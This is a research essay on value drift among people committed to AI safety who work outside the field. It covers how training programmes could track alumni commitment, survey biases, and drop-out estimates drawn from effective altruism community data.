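# Value drift and lasting commitment to AI safety among people in non-safety jobs

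## What value drift means and which jobs are in question

Value drift is a change over time that leaves a person less motivated to act on an altruistic goal they once held. It matters to AI safety because many people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI do other work for a living. For example, someone might finish a training fellowship, or read enough to become worried, then take a job on a product team, in a university department or in a hospital, intending to return to the problem later. No published study found so far follows exactly this group, so it is not known how many of them still do anything for AI safety five years later.

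AI safety work is meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing aims that nobody intended. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, recruits for alignment (getting a system to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), security and governance. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 received offers. Some of the others will have entered the field another way, but many presumably took or kept jobs outside it.

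Most of the evidence on whether people like this stay committed comes from the effective altruism (EA) community, a movement that tries to find and take the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in AI safety came through EA, and the two remain close. For example, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA, now focuses on helping AI go well (Arden Koehler, 2025, *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*). EA's 2024 community survey drew roughly 1,850 responses (Siobhan Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*), and members have also checked old contacts and attendance lists to see who is still involved. AI safety programmes have had less time to follow their alumni. MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22, so its earliest alumni are only now reaching five years. EA figures are therefore the best substitute,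 but they measure involvement in EA across all its causes, and a person can leave EA and stay committed to AI safety, or the reverse.

### From value drift to drop-out

Joey Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, described drift as people becoming less motivated over time to do altruistic things. Changing causes does not count as drift under this definition. Someone who moves a 10% donation from an AI research institute to a malaria charity has not drifted, although their contribution to AI safety has ended.

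He wanted the concept for planning. If drift is rare, a person can spend eight years building skills in an ordinary career and then move into altruistic work. If it is common, that plan is worth much less, because the person may no longer want to make the move after eight years.

Savoie, however, measured behaviour. He sorted people he had met in his first year in EA by how large a part the movement played in their lives. Five years later, about half were no longer at the same level, either because they had left or because they had cut back. When asked afterwards, he guessed from a quick look that about three quarters of those who left the more dedicated group had moved to the less dedicated one, and so were still active.

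*Review of 'value drift' estimates, and several new estimates* (Benjamin Todd, 2020) defines the drop-out rate as the rate at which people both stop engaging with the EA community and stop working on paths that the community commonly considers high-impact. Taking an ordinary job therefore does not by itself make someone a drop-out. Where he could, Todd separately reported reduced involvement, meaning that someone does noticeably less without stopping. He declined to judge whether people had left for good or bad reasons. According to a clarification in the discussion of the review, someone who had taken a different job in order to do a lot of good would still count as involved, unless the plan looked badly misguided.

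The test gives odd results for AI safety. Under it, a programmer who goes to EA meetups every month but has done nothing about AI since her fellowship is not a drop-out, and neither is one who has dropped the EA label but works on safety every weekend. The second type may be getting common. Mjreard's *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* describes a great many people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety, though this is an impression with no count behind it. Commitment to AI safety needs its own test, and the workable one is action that an outsider could observe: work, research, giving, advocacy or applications for safety roles.

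### Changed values and changed actions

One of the first readers to reply to Savoie at length objected to the word "value". If a member moves to another city and contributes less, her values may have changed, but she may also care as much as before and have lost motivation, or have fewer people around to run projects with. The reader pointed out that the data fit all of these explanations, and that people who share the goals but struggle to act on them need a different response from people who no longer share them.

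Savoie agreed with much of this. He suggested splitting the idea into value change, such as coming to care more about people in one's own country than about people elsewhere, and action change, such as giving up a vegetarian diet after a move makes it awkward, while still thinking it right. He would generally not count a mere loss of capacity, such as from carpal tunnel syndrome. But he kept "value drift" as a catch-all, partly because a change of values will probably lead to a change of action in time. Darius Meissner, in *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift*, drew a similar distinction between value drift, meaning internal changes in values or motivation, and lifestyle drift, meaning changes in circumstances that make the values hard to act on. His examples of lifestyle drift include a larger house and a fancier wedding. Since circumstances don't force anyone to have a fancier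 wedding, the two categories are hard to separate.

The same reader then made a stronger claim, that action usually changes first and values follow, because people work out what they care about partly from what they find themselves doing. The reader called this a known result in psychology but didn't name a study. If the claim is right, it reverses Savoie's reason for lumping the two together, and his own example fits it rather well. The example is Alice, a fictional student based on several real cases. She joins her university's EA group, takes a giving pledge and does an internship at an EA organisation. The group declines while she is away. A hard academic year keeps her from reviving it, she starts seeing someone who does not share the interest, and she stops reading. She takes a consulting job for the skills and puts off donating, first to get settled and then to build up six months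 of savings. She ends up giving a little over 1% and thinks of EA as something she did in college. Alice never rejects an argument for helping others, and by the time she senses that her heart is less in it, she has already stopped doing most of what her commitment consisted of.

A composite cannot show how common that sequence is, but a first-hand account under Meissner's post describes a similar one. The writer left a job at a non-profit to train as a nurse practitioner, partly under EA influence, and did not join the EA community in Boston while studying. The writer avoided discussing with classmates how little difference one more clinician makes, because clinicians do not like to hear it. A long relationship with a partner who understood these views ended, student debt built up, and salary became a priority for the first job. The writer concluded, "I can tell you my values drifted." But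 EA had stayed at the back of the writer's mind throughout, and the account ends with a plan to return. It is hard to tell, perhaps even for the writer, whether the writer's values changed or only the surroundings did.

If values weaken first, someone starting an ordinary job has reason to use a commitment device, an arrangement made now that makes the goal harder to abandon later, such as a public pledge. If actions stop first, they would do better to seek surroundings that keep them active. The reader who raised the objection conceded that the practical answers might not differ much, which seems right for people who are still active. The answers differ a good deal for people who have already stopped, because a training programme can win back an alumnus who only lacks an opening by finding one, but a job lead does little for someone who has stopped caring.

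Mistaking one for the other also does harm. The reader had recently had a baby and found that people in EA assumed a loss of interest in having an impact, though they never assumed this about the baby's father. People in the community often hear about opportunities by word of mouth. Once others presume that someone has drifted, they stop passing on openings, which can cause that person to drift.

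### Whether drift is a loss

Savoie compared drift to gaining weight in middle age, which nobody expects and sensible habits guard against. Several readers disliked the comparison. One wrote that someone who cuts back sharply after starting a family would probably say that EA still matters but their spouse and children now matter more, and that neither the younger nor the older self need regret the change. Another thought that often the younger self would have been dismayed, while the older self is content and calls the change wisdom. That reader saw no safe default, because taking no precautions is itself a decision to accept whatever one becomes.

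A further reply argued for trusting the later self. If a person thought a plan was good and three years later thinks it was not, the second opinion is, other things equal, more likely to be correct, so binding the later self needs a strong justification. This argument works when the person has learned something in between, but it is weaker when they have merely got used to something. Both views appear in the replies to Toon Alfrink's post *Against value drift*, which held that people's incentives usually change, not their values. One reply described worry about drift as a fear of learning that one was wrong. Another answered that living in the San Francisco Bay Area and seeing extremes of wealth every day had dulled the writer's frustration at inequality, without any argument playing a part.

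The community's usual idea of drift is also narrow. *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?* (Marisa, 2019) compares Savoie's narrow definition with a broad one, any change in values, and observes that only drift in the narrow sense is almost certainly bad. On the broad definition, becoming an altruist is also drift, and the new altruist's old friends might see it that way. Leaving EA doesn't show that someone has become less altruistic either. One of Savoie's readers could think of seven people who had left EA or had tried it and not stayed. Five were as altruistic as before and had gone because they disliked the social atmosphere or thought EA was ineffective at its own goals, though seven acquaintances are too few to show how common this is. *The EA movement's values are drifting* argues that the movement's values can change too, in which case a member whose values stayed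 the same may appear to have drifted.

### Four outcomes

For AI safety it helps to keep four outcomes apart. The people here are fictional.

Ana writes payment software but still contributes to AI safety. She gives a tenth of her salary to safety research, spends most Saturdays on an open-source tool for testing models, and applies for a safety role about once a year.

Tomasz is willing to work in AI safety but hasn't been able to. His visa depends on his postdoctoral post in chemistry. He has applied for eleven safety roles without getting an interview, and with a small child at home he has no free evenings.

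Priya used to write about AI policy in her spare time. Then she read about pandemic preparedness, and an argument persuaded her that an engineered pandemic was the nearer danger and mattered more. She moved her donations and her evenings to that cause.

Daniel works on subscription features for a chatbot at an AI lab. His views haven't changed, but he has lost interest in AI safety. He stopped reading about it in his second year, let a monthly donation lapse when his card expired, and is slightly bored when friends bring it up.

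Of the four, only Daniel has drifted in Savoie's sense. Priya has not dropped out by Todd's test, since EA counts pandemic work as high-impact. Tomasz might well count as a drop-out if he has also lost touch with the community, though he would take a safety job immediately if offered one. A programme that asks only whether its alumni now work on AI safety would group Tomasz, Priya and Daniel together, and might include Ana.

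The AI safety field loses work from Tomasz, Priya and Daniel, though Tomasz's is probably the easiest to recover. Whether the world also loses from Priya's move depends on whether she was right to switch causes. A funder who paid to train her for AI safety can fairly count her move as a loss, but a funder who supports both causes may not. Daniel's change is a loss to the field and by the standards he held when he was younger, though he no longer minds.

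Real cases like Priya's and Daniel's are harder to tell apart than these examples suggest, because people who have lost interest can usually find an argument to justify it. Meissner suggests that people write a letter to their later selves listing the kinds of change they would accept, such as those that come from being better informed. The letter would make it harder for them to pass off drift as insight later.

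Many real people fall between Ana and Daniel. One of Savoie's readers gave about 15% of income, or $30,000, and spent about 20 hours a week on EA projects. In college, this reader had expected to give around $100,000 a year or work on such projects full time, and was unsure how bad a drift this was. Another reader replied that the college expectation had perhaps never been likely. That seems right, because reduced involvement is meaningful only when compared with what a person was actually doing at the start.

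### Four kinds of job

A non-safety job is one whose assigned work is not AI safety. These jobs leave people with different resources for contributing to safety. The entries below are generalisations from the usual terms of each kind of work, and any of them may be wrong for a particular contract or manager.

| Job | Time | Money | Contacts in AI safety | Freedom to speak about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
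| Product or capabilities work at an AI lab | Often little | A lot, partly in shares that take years to vest | Many, often in the same building | Narrow, because of confidentiality and a stake in the employer |
| Other industry | Evenings and weekends, fairly predictable | Moderate to high | Few, unless the person seeks them out | Wide, unless the employer sells AI or depends on it |
| Academic post on another subject | Flexible, with some choice of research topic | Modest | Some, through students and nearby groups | Wide, less so before a permanent post |
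| Unrelated work, such as nursing | Depends on shifts | Often modest | Almost none | Wide, with little inside knowledge to share |

People at AI labs know the most about how companies build and test advanced models, but they are also the least free to talk about it. The labs are an obvious place to work for people with safety training. The discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* quotes one opinion that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the labs.

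The line between safety work and other work can be blurry inside a lab. Three early alumni of MATS reported working on AI capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the stage where a model learns from a very large body of data. Another described the job as "alignment and pretraining" at the same company, and the third was at an incubator, working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Only the first clearly holds a non-safety job, and even then we can't tell from a job title what someone does outside work.

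In lab jobs, unlike most of the others, the assigned work may itself add to the risk. Someone who spends ten hours a week on safety and forty making models more capable could be entirely sincere and still do harm on balance, but would count as a success in a retention figure.

In other jobs, people may drift simply because AI risk rarely comes up at work. An engineer at a payments firm can go months without hearing a colleague mention it, so her commitment depends on what she arranges outside work. Academics have some control over their research questions, so an economist or a linguist can write a paper relevant to AI safety without changing employer. A nurse can't do this at work and has to contribute money or any free time her shifts leave.

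## Following up people trained in AI safety

A training programme would have to try to contact all its alumni over several years, and ask about more than their job titles, to find out how many resemble Ana and how many resemble Daniel. Several programmes instead publish the share of alumni who now work in AI safety, often about 80%. Funders can use that figure, but it omits most of what someone about to take an ordinary job would want to know. It also tends to be based on the alumni who were easiest to find.

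### How to follow a cohort

A follow-up begins with a list of everyone the programme accepts. The programme records each name on acceptance and never removes it, even if the person leaves halfway through. A list compiled years later from an alumni chat channel will leave out the people who lost touch, who are the most important to include in a study of drift.

Small changes in who is counted can change the results a lot. MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024 and first reported that 7% of respondents (five people) were working on AI capabilities, meaning work that makes models more powerful. It then noticed that two of the five had not finished the programme within the period it was studying, and that two more had replied only in September, too late for the statistics. The corrected figure is 1.4%, or one person. Including the two late replies would make it 4.1%, but MATS thought this misleading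 because it had also excluded other alumni who replied late.

The programme should measure time from when a person enters a non-safety job. If an alumna spends three years at a safety institute and then joins a bank, counting from graduation would credit her with three years of commitment in an ordinary job she has only just started. Alumni will start at different times, so the programme should compare everyone's first year in such a job, then everyone's second year, and so on. When someone moves into a safety job, the programme should stop counting and record the move as the reason, since that person has neither drifted nor stayed committed in an ordinary job. It should also record what each person is doing for AI safety when they enter the non-safety job, because otherwise it cannot recognise reduced involvement later.

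Before anyone looks at the outcomes, the programme has to decide what counts as contributing. One possible rule is that a person contributed in a given year if they did at least one of these things:

- spent 40 hours or more on safety research, software or organising outside their assigned work
- gave at least 1% of their income to AI safety
- published or spoke publicly on the subject, or lobbied for a policy
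- applied for a safety role, fellowship or grant

These thresholds are examples, and another programme might reasonably double them. But each programme should set its thresholds beforehand, since staff who like an alumnus will be tempted to count a podcast and two meetups as enough. If possible, someone who doesn't know the alumni should classify them. The programme should also record the kind of job, because a product engineer at an AI lab who gives 1% to safety research is in a rather different position from a nurse who gives the same.

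The program then tries to find every participant. A short survey and a couple of reminders will reach some people. For the rest, staff can check professional profiles, publications and code repositories, or ask a mentor. It helps to get permission for this at admission, when people are more likely to reply.

Public searches can find papers and job titles, but they usually miss donations and failed applications. Anyone who looked up Ana would find an engineer at a payments company and might miss her donations and the work she does on Saturdays. A search can therefore show that someone is contributing, but it can seldom show that they have stopped. If a search finds nothing, the programme should record the person as "unknown" and report the number of unknowns separately, rather than counting them as either still contributing or stopped.

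Finally, the programme repeats these steps every year with the same list of people and the same questions. Most published alumni counts aren't repeated this way, so they can't show when people stop.

### The yearly exit rate

The yearly exit rate is the share of people committed at the start of a year who are no longer committed at its end. Without it, the percentage of alumni still committed is hard to interpret. Suppose two programmes both report that 60% of their alumni in ordinary jobs are still committed, but one asked after two years and the other after eight. If a share S remains after t years and people leave at a steady rate, the yearly exit rate is 1 − S^(1/t), which is about 23% for the first programme and 6% for the second. At 23% a year, only 13% would remain committed after eight years.

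The exit rate probably varies from year to year, which is another reason to measure each year separately. If most exits come in the first year, a programme should focus on keeping in touch with people who have just started a job. Early phone calls won't help much if most exits come in the fifth year.

The table below shows a fictional cohort of 100 alumni who were all committed when they started ordinary jobs. The lower exit rate is calculated as if everyone who lost touch during the year was still committed at its end, and the higher rate as if none of them were.

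| Year in the job | Committed and in an ordinary job at the start | Stopped | Moved to a safety job | Lost touch | Yearly exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20–30% |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10–23% |
| 3 | 40 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5–18% |

Multiplying the shares who stayed committed each year gives an estimate of the chance of staying committed through three years in an ordinary job. The optimistic estimate is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 68%, and the pessimistic one is 0.70 × 0.77 × 0.825, or 44%. Both leave out people once they move to a safety job, which assumes they would otherwise have stayed committed at about the same rate as the others. The people who moved were probably keener than average, so the estimates may be slightly low for the cohort as a whole.

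At the end of year three, 19 of the 100 work in AI safety, 30 are in ordinary jobs and still contributing, 28 have stopped and 23 can't be traced. The programme could truthfully report either that 19% of its alumni work in AI safety or that 64% of the alumni it traced (49 of the 77) remain committed. A funder comparing two programmes might therefore see a difference that comes only from which figure each one chose to report.

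### People who don't reply

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members who can still be found. Readers of recruitment pages can easily make this error. *Alumni outcomes*, from the ERA research fellowship, profiles alumni who are actively working to reduce risks from advanced AI. Such profiles are a sensible way to attract applicants, but readers can't tell from them how many alumni do something else. Counts of successes can mislead in the same way. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues report that their student group placed at least 15 members in AI safety roles in what they call an outlier year. How impressive that is depends on the group's size, since 15 people would be most of a group of 20 but only 5% of a group of 300.

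A survey sent to everyone avoids part of this problem, but the people who answer may still differ from those who don't. *Predicting Whether MAIA Worked* (Klinger, 2026) discusses this difficulty for an unrelated digital tool and notes that the bias can go in either direction. AI safety alumni with good news are probably the most likely to reply, and those who lost interest years ago may not open the email. But alumni still looking for work have a reason to stay on good terms with the programme, while those with demanding research jobs may not find time to answer. In the 2024 MATS survey, 39% of respondents said they would benefit from job recommendations, so some did have a practical reason to answer. Even so, alumni surveys seem more likely to overstate good outcomes than to understate them.

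We can calculate how much difference the missing replies could make. MATS heard from 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. That implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 did not reply. Among the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if its aims are bad), and another 29% did alignment research independently. Together, these groups made up 78% of respondents, or 56 people.

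The true share of alumni in alignment work was between 36% (56 of 157), if none of the 85 who did not reply were in it, and 90% (141 of 157), if all of them were. This 54-point range equals the percentage of alumni who did not reply, so surveying more people would narrow it only if a larger fraction answered. A programme that traced 95% of its alumni would have a range of only five points, even with a small cohort.

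Neither extreme is believable. If the missing alumni were half as likely as the respondents to be in alignment work, the overall share was about 57%, and if they were three-quarters as likely, it was about 67%. A reasonable guess for early MATS alumni in 2024 is therefore between the high fifties and the high seventies. That is still a good result for a research fellowship, but the calculation covers only jobs, so it doesn't show whether alumni outside alignment work had lost interest.

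### Counts from other programmes

Of these counts, the one for BlueDot's 2022 alignment course has the best list of participants. The course accepted 342 of its 450 applicants. From the application forms, staff estimated that 18 of those accepted, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. In 2024, staff checked each participant's online presence, sent a survey, and concluded that 123 of the 342, or 36%, were working on AI safety more or less full time.

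The 36% is a share of everyone accepted to the course, including people who may have barely attended (the course kept poor attendance records that year). The MATS survey's figure is 78%, though it would also be 36% if MATS had counted everyone it didn't hear from as a no. MATS is a full research fellowship and may well have the higher true share, but some of the difference must come from how the two figures were counted.

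The BlueDot figures still don't give an exit rate, because the rise from 18 to 123 is a net change. If ten of the original 18 had left the field and 115 other people had entered it, the total would be the same. Among the newcomers, the staff counted 85 who had already hoped to work in AI safety at the start and 20 who had expressed no interest in such a career. This breakdown helps in judging how much credit the course deserves, but not how long people stay.

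For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni from nine research and placement fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. He estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety. When a reader asked how he had defined this, he replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He used AI tools to extract the data and described the result as directional.

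The 80% figure is probably inflated because the dataset includes people who were still on a fellowship and leaves out alumni who didn't mention theirs on LinkedIn. Clay thinks between a third and a half of all alumni mention it. Someone who has moved into insurance has less reason to list three months of AI safety research than someone applying for another job in the field. About 11% of the people in the dataset went on to a further fellowship, so some of the 80% may also have been in temporary positions. Clay lists the share still in the field after one, two and three years as an open question that the dataset could help answer.

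MATS has a more recent survey, but it is hard to draw conclusions from. It received 123 replies from alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and an unsigned analysis, written to help plan the next admissions round, covers 106 of them. According to the analysis, which gives no response rate, the respondents lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. Nearly a third of the 106 came from the two newest cohorts, who had had little time to leave the field.

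Its numbers are also inconsistent. In the written conclusions, 50–80% or more of alumni work at AI safety organisations, but in the table the share is between 83% and 100% for every cohort. Combining the cohorts gives about 95% at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Someone on a lab's safety team might belong in both groups, but 81% is far higher than everything else known about these alumni would suggest. A coding mistake seems the most likely explanation. The analysis also treats blank answers as "no", so an alumnus who skipped the funding question counts as unfunded. Until someone resolves these problems, the survey is weak evidence about where alumni work.

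In a call for applicants to its summer 2026 programme, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. In another announcement for the same programme, it wrote that about 80% of alumni do so, without limiting the graduation date. The first figure is more useful because everyone it covers graduated at least a year earlier. MATS said in 2024 that it was separately looking up where each alumnus worked, so the 80% may come from a search of the whole list. If so, it is better evidence than the 2024 survey and suggests that alumni who did not reply to the survey were not so different from those who did.

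The figures of 78% in 2024 and 80% in 2026 don't show that hardly anyone leaves. The later figure covers additional cohorts, and people who find a safety job late can offset those who leave. MATS could find out how many people leave by matching names across its surveys. Even a few dozen people who answered in both 2024 and 2025 would give a first estimate of how many left the field in between, though only among people willing to answer twice.

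MATS also followed up a smaller group, the 36 scholars who continued their research in a four-month extension in spring 2024. About five months after the extension ended, MATS gathered information from 18 of them, of whom 11 (61%) were working full time on AI safety. For both this group and Clay's dataset, the bounds calculation shows that the true percentage could be far from the headline figure.

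| Count | People on the list | People traced | In AI safety, among those traced | Possible share of the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni, 2024 | About 157 | 72 | 78% | 36–90% |
| MATS extension, December 2024 | 36 | 18 | 61% full time | 31–81% |
| Clay, nine fellowships | Roughly 1,300–1,900 | 647 | About 80% | 27–93% |

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into short research projects with a mentor. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, combined a survey with tracking of participants and estimated that 5–10% plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The estimate leaves out participants who would have become researchers anyway, so it is not comparable with an 80% placement rate and does not mean that 90% of participants lost interest. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Holton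 and Yagudin disclose that the directors of their firm, Arb Research, are camp alumni.

### Alumni in other jobs

These sources contain little about alumni who took ordinary jobs. In the 2024 MATS survey, 16 of the 72 respondents chose neither of the two alignment categories. One of the alumni quoted in the MATS report, a postdoc on another subject, wrote, "In my spare time, I continue to think about alignment research." Another, asked about career plans, had been applying for years to any safety position that fitted their constraints and was starting to doubt that they would add much. A third said that the programme had left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their interest and involvement, though they didn't attribute this entirely to MATS.

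Under the rule suggested above, the applicant counts as committed because applications are observable. The postdoc is harder to classify because thinking about alignment in the evenings might lead to a paper or might amount to reading a few posts, and a survey would need a question to distinguish the two. The third person may have cut back or stopped. A question about employment could put all three in the same category.

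The follow-up of the extension group is the only one of these counts with a middle category for people who contribute to AI safety without doing so full time. Of the 18 scholars, MATS counted 11 in full-time safety work, four doing some safety-related work and three without employment. One of the 18 was building skills in an industry job outside AI safety and was presumably counted among the four, being neither unemployed nor in full-time safety work. But the middle category covers only four people at a single point five months after a programme, and it could include PhD students as well as people in ordinary jobs.

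The three unemployed scholars may have been very committed. At least one had been aiming for a job at a frontier lab. MATS thought it had partly failed to prepare them for life after the programme, and attributed such cases to weak backup plans, gaps in skills and the difficulty of moving from supervised research into industry. If people in this position run out of savings, they will probably take whatever job they can get, and nobody is measuring the commitment of people who do that.

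Some scholars were already considering other paths before they left. Sixteen people, most of them from the London office, answered a survey near the end of the extension. A minority, no more than 30%, raised alternatives such as working on other causes or "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Some also wondered whether alignment was solvable. A programme that recorded these plans by name could check them later. Someone who had planned to earn to give would still count as committed if they were donating. Someone who had come to think the problem unsolvable might have good reasons, and the programme would want to ask about them.

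Clay's dataset gives a rough idea of how many people end up in non-safety jobs. If 80% of the 647 people were in AI safety, about 130 were not. In reply to a question, Clay estimated that around 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs but outside the safety teams. If he did not count them as being in AI safety, about 100 people were in other industry jobs, academia, government, unrelated work or no work. He did not record what any of them did in their free time.

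Clay's 4.5% is higher than the 1.4% of MATS respondents who said they worked on capabilities. One possible explanation is that people in capabilities jobs may be reluctant to tell a safety programme, whereas their LinkedIn profiles show their employer anyway. But his category is also wider, because it includes lab employees such as lawyers and salespeople, and his data cover more programmes and a later date. The MATS figure represents only one person, so the comparison is weak evidence.

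None of these datasets, then, properly separates alumni who contribute from an ordinary job from alumni who have stopped. This matters most when many alumni are outside AI safety. BlueDot's 2022 course had 219 participants who were not working full time in the field. The share of the cohort still acting on the goal in 2024 was 36% if none of those 219 contributed in any other way, and 57% if a third of them did. A funder would judge the course quite differently in these two cases, and one extra survey question about the past year's work, donations and applications would have helped to tell them apart.

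The people programmes turned down are an even better group to follow. They wanted to do the work enough to fill in a long application, and many presumably ended up in non-safety jobs. Each programme already has their names, application dates and scores. It could ask for their consent and follow them in the same way as its fellows.

Comparing fellows with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place would show how much a fellowship contributes to commitment. In 2024, 30% of the MATS alumni who responded to a survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might have stayed involved even without the fellowship. None of the large programmes seems to have published such a comparison.

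## Drop-out estimates from the effective altruism community

The effective altruism community has older records than any AI safety programme, and since 2018 several people have used them to count who stayed. Their estimates of how many leave within about five years range from almost nobody to about half, mostly because they tracked different groups of people and defined leaving differently. No estimate covers AI safety specifically, and none reports people in ordinary jobs separately, though some samples include many of them.

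### Savoie's acquaintances

Joey Savoie's count of people he had met in his first year in EA included only those who had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by working for an EA organisation, running a local group or taking the 10% Pledge, a public promise to give a tenth of one's income. He also had to know them well enough to say what had become of them five years later. This left 38 people. He called 16 of them "50% donors" because EA had come first in most of their life decisions, and the other 22 "10% donors" because it had been one consideration among several. The labels refer to dedication, so someone working long hours at an EA charity could be a 50% donor without giving any money.

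After five years, 9 of the 16 donors at 50% and 8 of the 22 at 10% were still at about the same level. No 10% donor had become a 50% donor, so 44% of the 50% donors and 64% of the 10% donors had moved down. People often quote these figures as drop-out rates. Todd's *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, his 2020 review under a second title, also calls them that before correcting the 44%.

Most of that 44% became less involved rather than leaving. Savoie's rough guess was that about three quarters of those who left the top group had only moved down a level. That would mean five of the seven were still active and the other two, or 12.5% of the 16, had left altogether.

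The 64% figure can't be corrected in the same way, because Savoie had no category below 10%. Someone who cut their giving from 10% to 3% counts among the 14 who moved down, just like someone who never thought about EA again. This is unfortunate because a person with an ordinary job and a sincere interest in AI safety probably resembles the 10% donors more than the 50% donors.

Savoie concluded that the more dedicated people drifted less, but with groups this small, a gap of 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. He suspected that his figures were too optimistic, since he tended to befriend dedicated people and lose touch with those who left. Many of the people who drifted had told him they were very confident of staying.

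### Early staff and retreat guests

One of Savoie's readers tried the same exercise on the 2011 team of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs many of the movement's events. The reader looked up all 17 members and judged that about three quarters were still highly dedicated six and a half years later. The reader appears to have counted the four people they found nothing about as lost, but one of them later went back to work at CEA. Another member, whom the reader had listed as running strategy for EA London, no longer really identified with EA by 2020. One man on the list clearly had an ordinary job. His homepage said that he worked at Google and was interested in effective altruism, and the reader seems to have counted him as still dedicated because of that sentence.

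Todd, who knew the group himself, judged in 2020 that three of the 17 had dropped out over nine years and that two more had reduced their involvement. One of the group pointed out that in 2011 they were all students and volunteers, and five hours a week for about a year was enough to get on the list. That is a reason not to treat them as the founders of a movement, who would be unusually unlikely to drop out. Todd and his colleagues also looked privately at the early staff of a second EA organisation and found a drop-out rate of about 14% over six years.

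The best of Todd's samples is the guest list of a CEA weekend retreat in 2014. The 69 people on it ranged from founders of the movement to people who had only recently heard of it. Several of his colleagues judged from memory who was still involved, then checked unclear cases against their own engagement data. They counted people as still involved if they were doing something at least as demanding as keeping the 10% Pledge. An engineer who gave a tenth of her salary and did nothing else would count, so this is a fair test for people in non-safety jobs. About ten of the 69 had dropped out after six years.

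Nearly all of those ten had been ordinary guests. The list marked 24 people as speakers and 14 as staff. CEA had assigned these labels in 2014, so later outcomes couldn't have influenced them. One speaker had dropped out, and no staff member clearly had. By 2020, 20 of the speakers and 12 of the staff were working at EA organisations. Without the speakers, the drop-out rate was 9 in 45, or 20%. Without the staff as well, it was roughly 9 in 31, or 29% over six years, which is between 5% and 6% a year. Todd doesn't say what jobs these 31 people had, but they are probably the closest match in any of his samples to someone who finishes a fellowship and goes back to ordinary work.

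Todd's last new sample consists of about 27 people whose career changes 80,000 Hours had at some point rated as its most valuable. They worked in a wide range of careers, and none had left EA. But 80,000 Hours had counted their changes only two years earlier on average, and Todd conceded that people may be unlikely to leave so soon after changing jobs. Zero departures out of 27 is also compatible with a true drop-out rate of up to 12% over two years, and at that rate 28% would have left after five years.

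### Todd's five-year estimates

Todd made four estimates from these samples and from Giving What We Can's figures on lapsed pledges. The yearly rates below assume that people leave at a steady pace.

| Group | Five-year estimate | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged, enthusiastic and with strong social ties to EA (about 500 people) | 10% | 2% |
| The 2,000 or so most engaged people | 20% | 4% |
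| People who rate their engagement 4 or 5 out of 5 but may lack social ties | 30% | 7% |
| Pledge takers with little other involvement | 40% | 10% |

Todd's estimates are judgements that he calls "not especially robust", and they assume that EA continues in roughly its present form. He gave most weight to the 24 speakers, then raised the drop-out estimate for the top group because he doubted that all 500 people in it were as well connected as the speakers. He guessed that the drop-out rate in years five to ten would be 50–75% of the rate in the first five years.

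It is also unclear what Todd was estimating. He says he is focusing on reduced involvement, yet a few lines later he calls the same numbers drop-out rates, and later writers have mostly taken them that way. The difference matters for someone about to take an ordinary job. A 30% chance of doing nothing in five years is much more serious than a 30% chance of doing noticeably less, which is not much of a warning because most people's commitments shrink when they start full-time work.

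An alumna at a payments firm who still cares about AI safety but knows nobody who works on it would fall in the third or fourth row. Her risk of dropping out would be between 7% and 10% a year if the estimates carry over to AI safety, which nobody has checked.

In the comments, a reader combined the samples whose sizes Todd had given, using a random-effects model, which assumes that each group has its own true rate and estimates the average of those rates. The estimated drop-out rate was about 23% over five years, with a 90% interval of 5% to 41%. Todd objected that the groups were too different to combine and suggested analysing highly engaged people separately from everyone else. The reader replied that random-effects models are designed for groups that differ, but withdrew the description of 23% as the true rate. When the reader added engagement to the model, the five-year rate was lower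 among highly engaged people, by 21 percentage points in one version and 31 in another (7% against 38%).

Todd's objection seems right for practical purposes. The average depends on which lists he had, and adding another list of EA employees would have lowered it without any change in people's behaviour. The 38% estimate is more useful to someone outside the core of the community, though it comes from a few small samples and depends on the model.

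### The 2018 EA Survey

Wildeford's *EA Survey 2018* had a far larger sample, because the EA Survey is open to anyone in the community. It estimated drop-out using two methods, which gave very different results.

The first method was to look for the same email address in different years. Of the people who gave an address in 2015, 16% used it again in the 2017 survey and 15% in the 2018 survey. Of those who gave one in 2017, 27% used it again in 2018. These figures are too low to be believable as retention rates. If 84% of the 2015 group had really left EA by 2017, it would be odd for the share to fall by only one point the next year. Most of the missing people had presumably changed their address or skipped the survey.

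His second method compared group totals instead of tracking individuals. About 1,500 people took the survey in 2014, so at least that many were involved by then. In 2018, 885 respondents said they had joined in 2014 or earlier. That is 59% of 1,500, so about 40% seemed to have left in four years. Wildeford trusted this method more and guessed the true retention rate was close to 60%.

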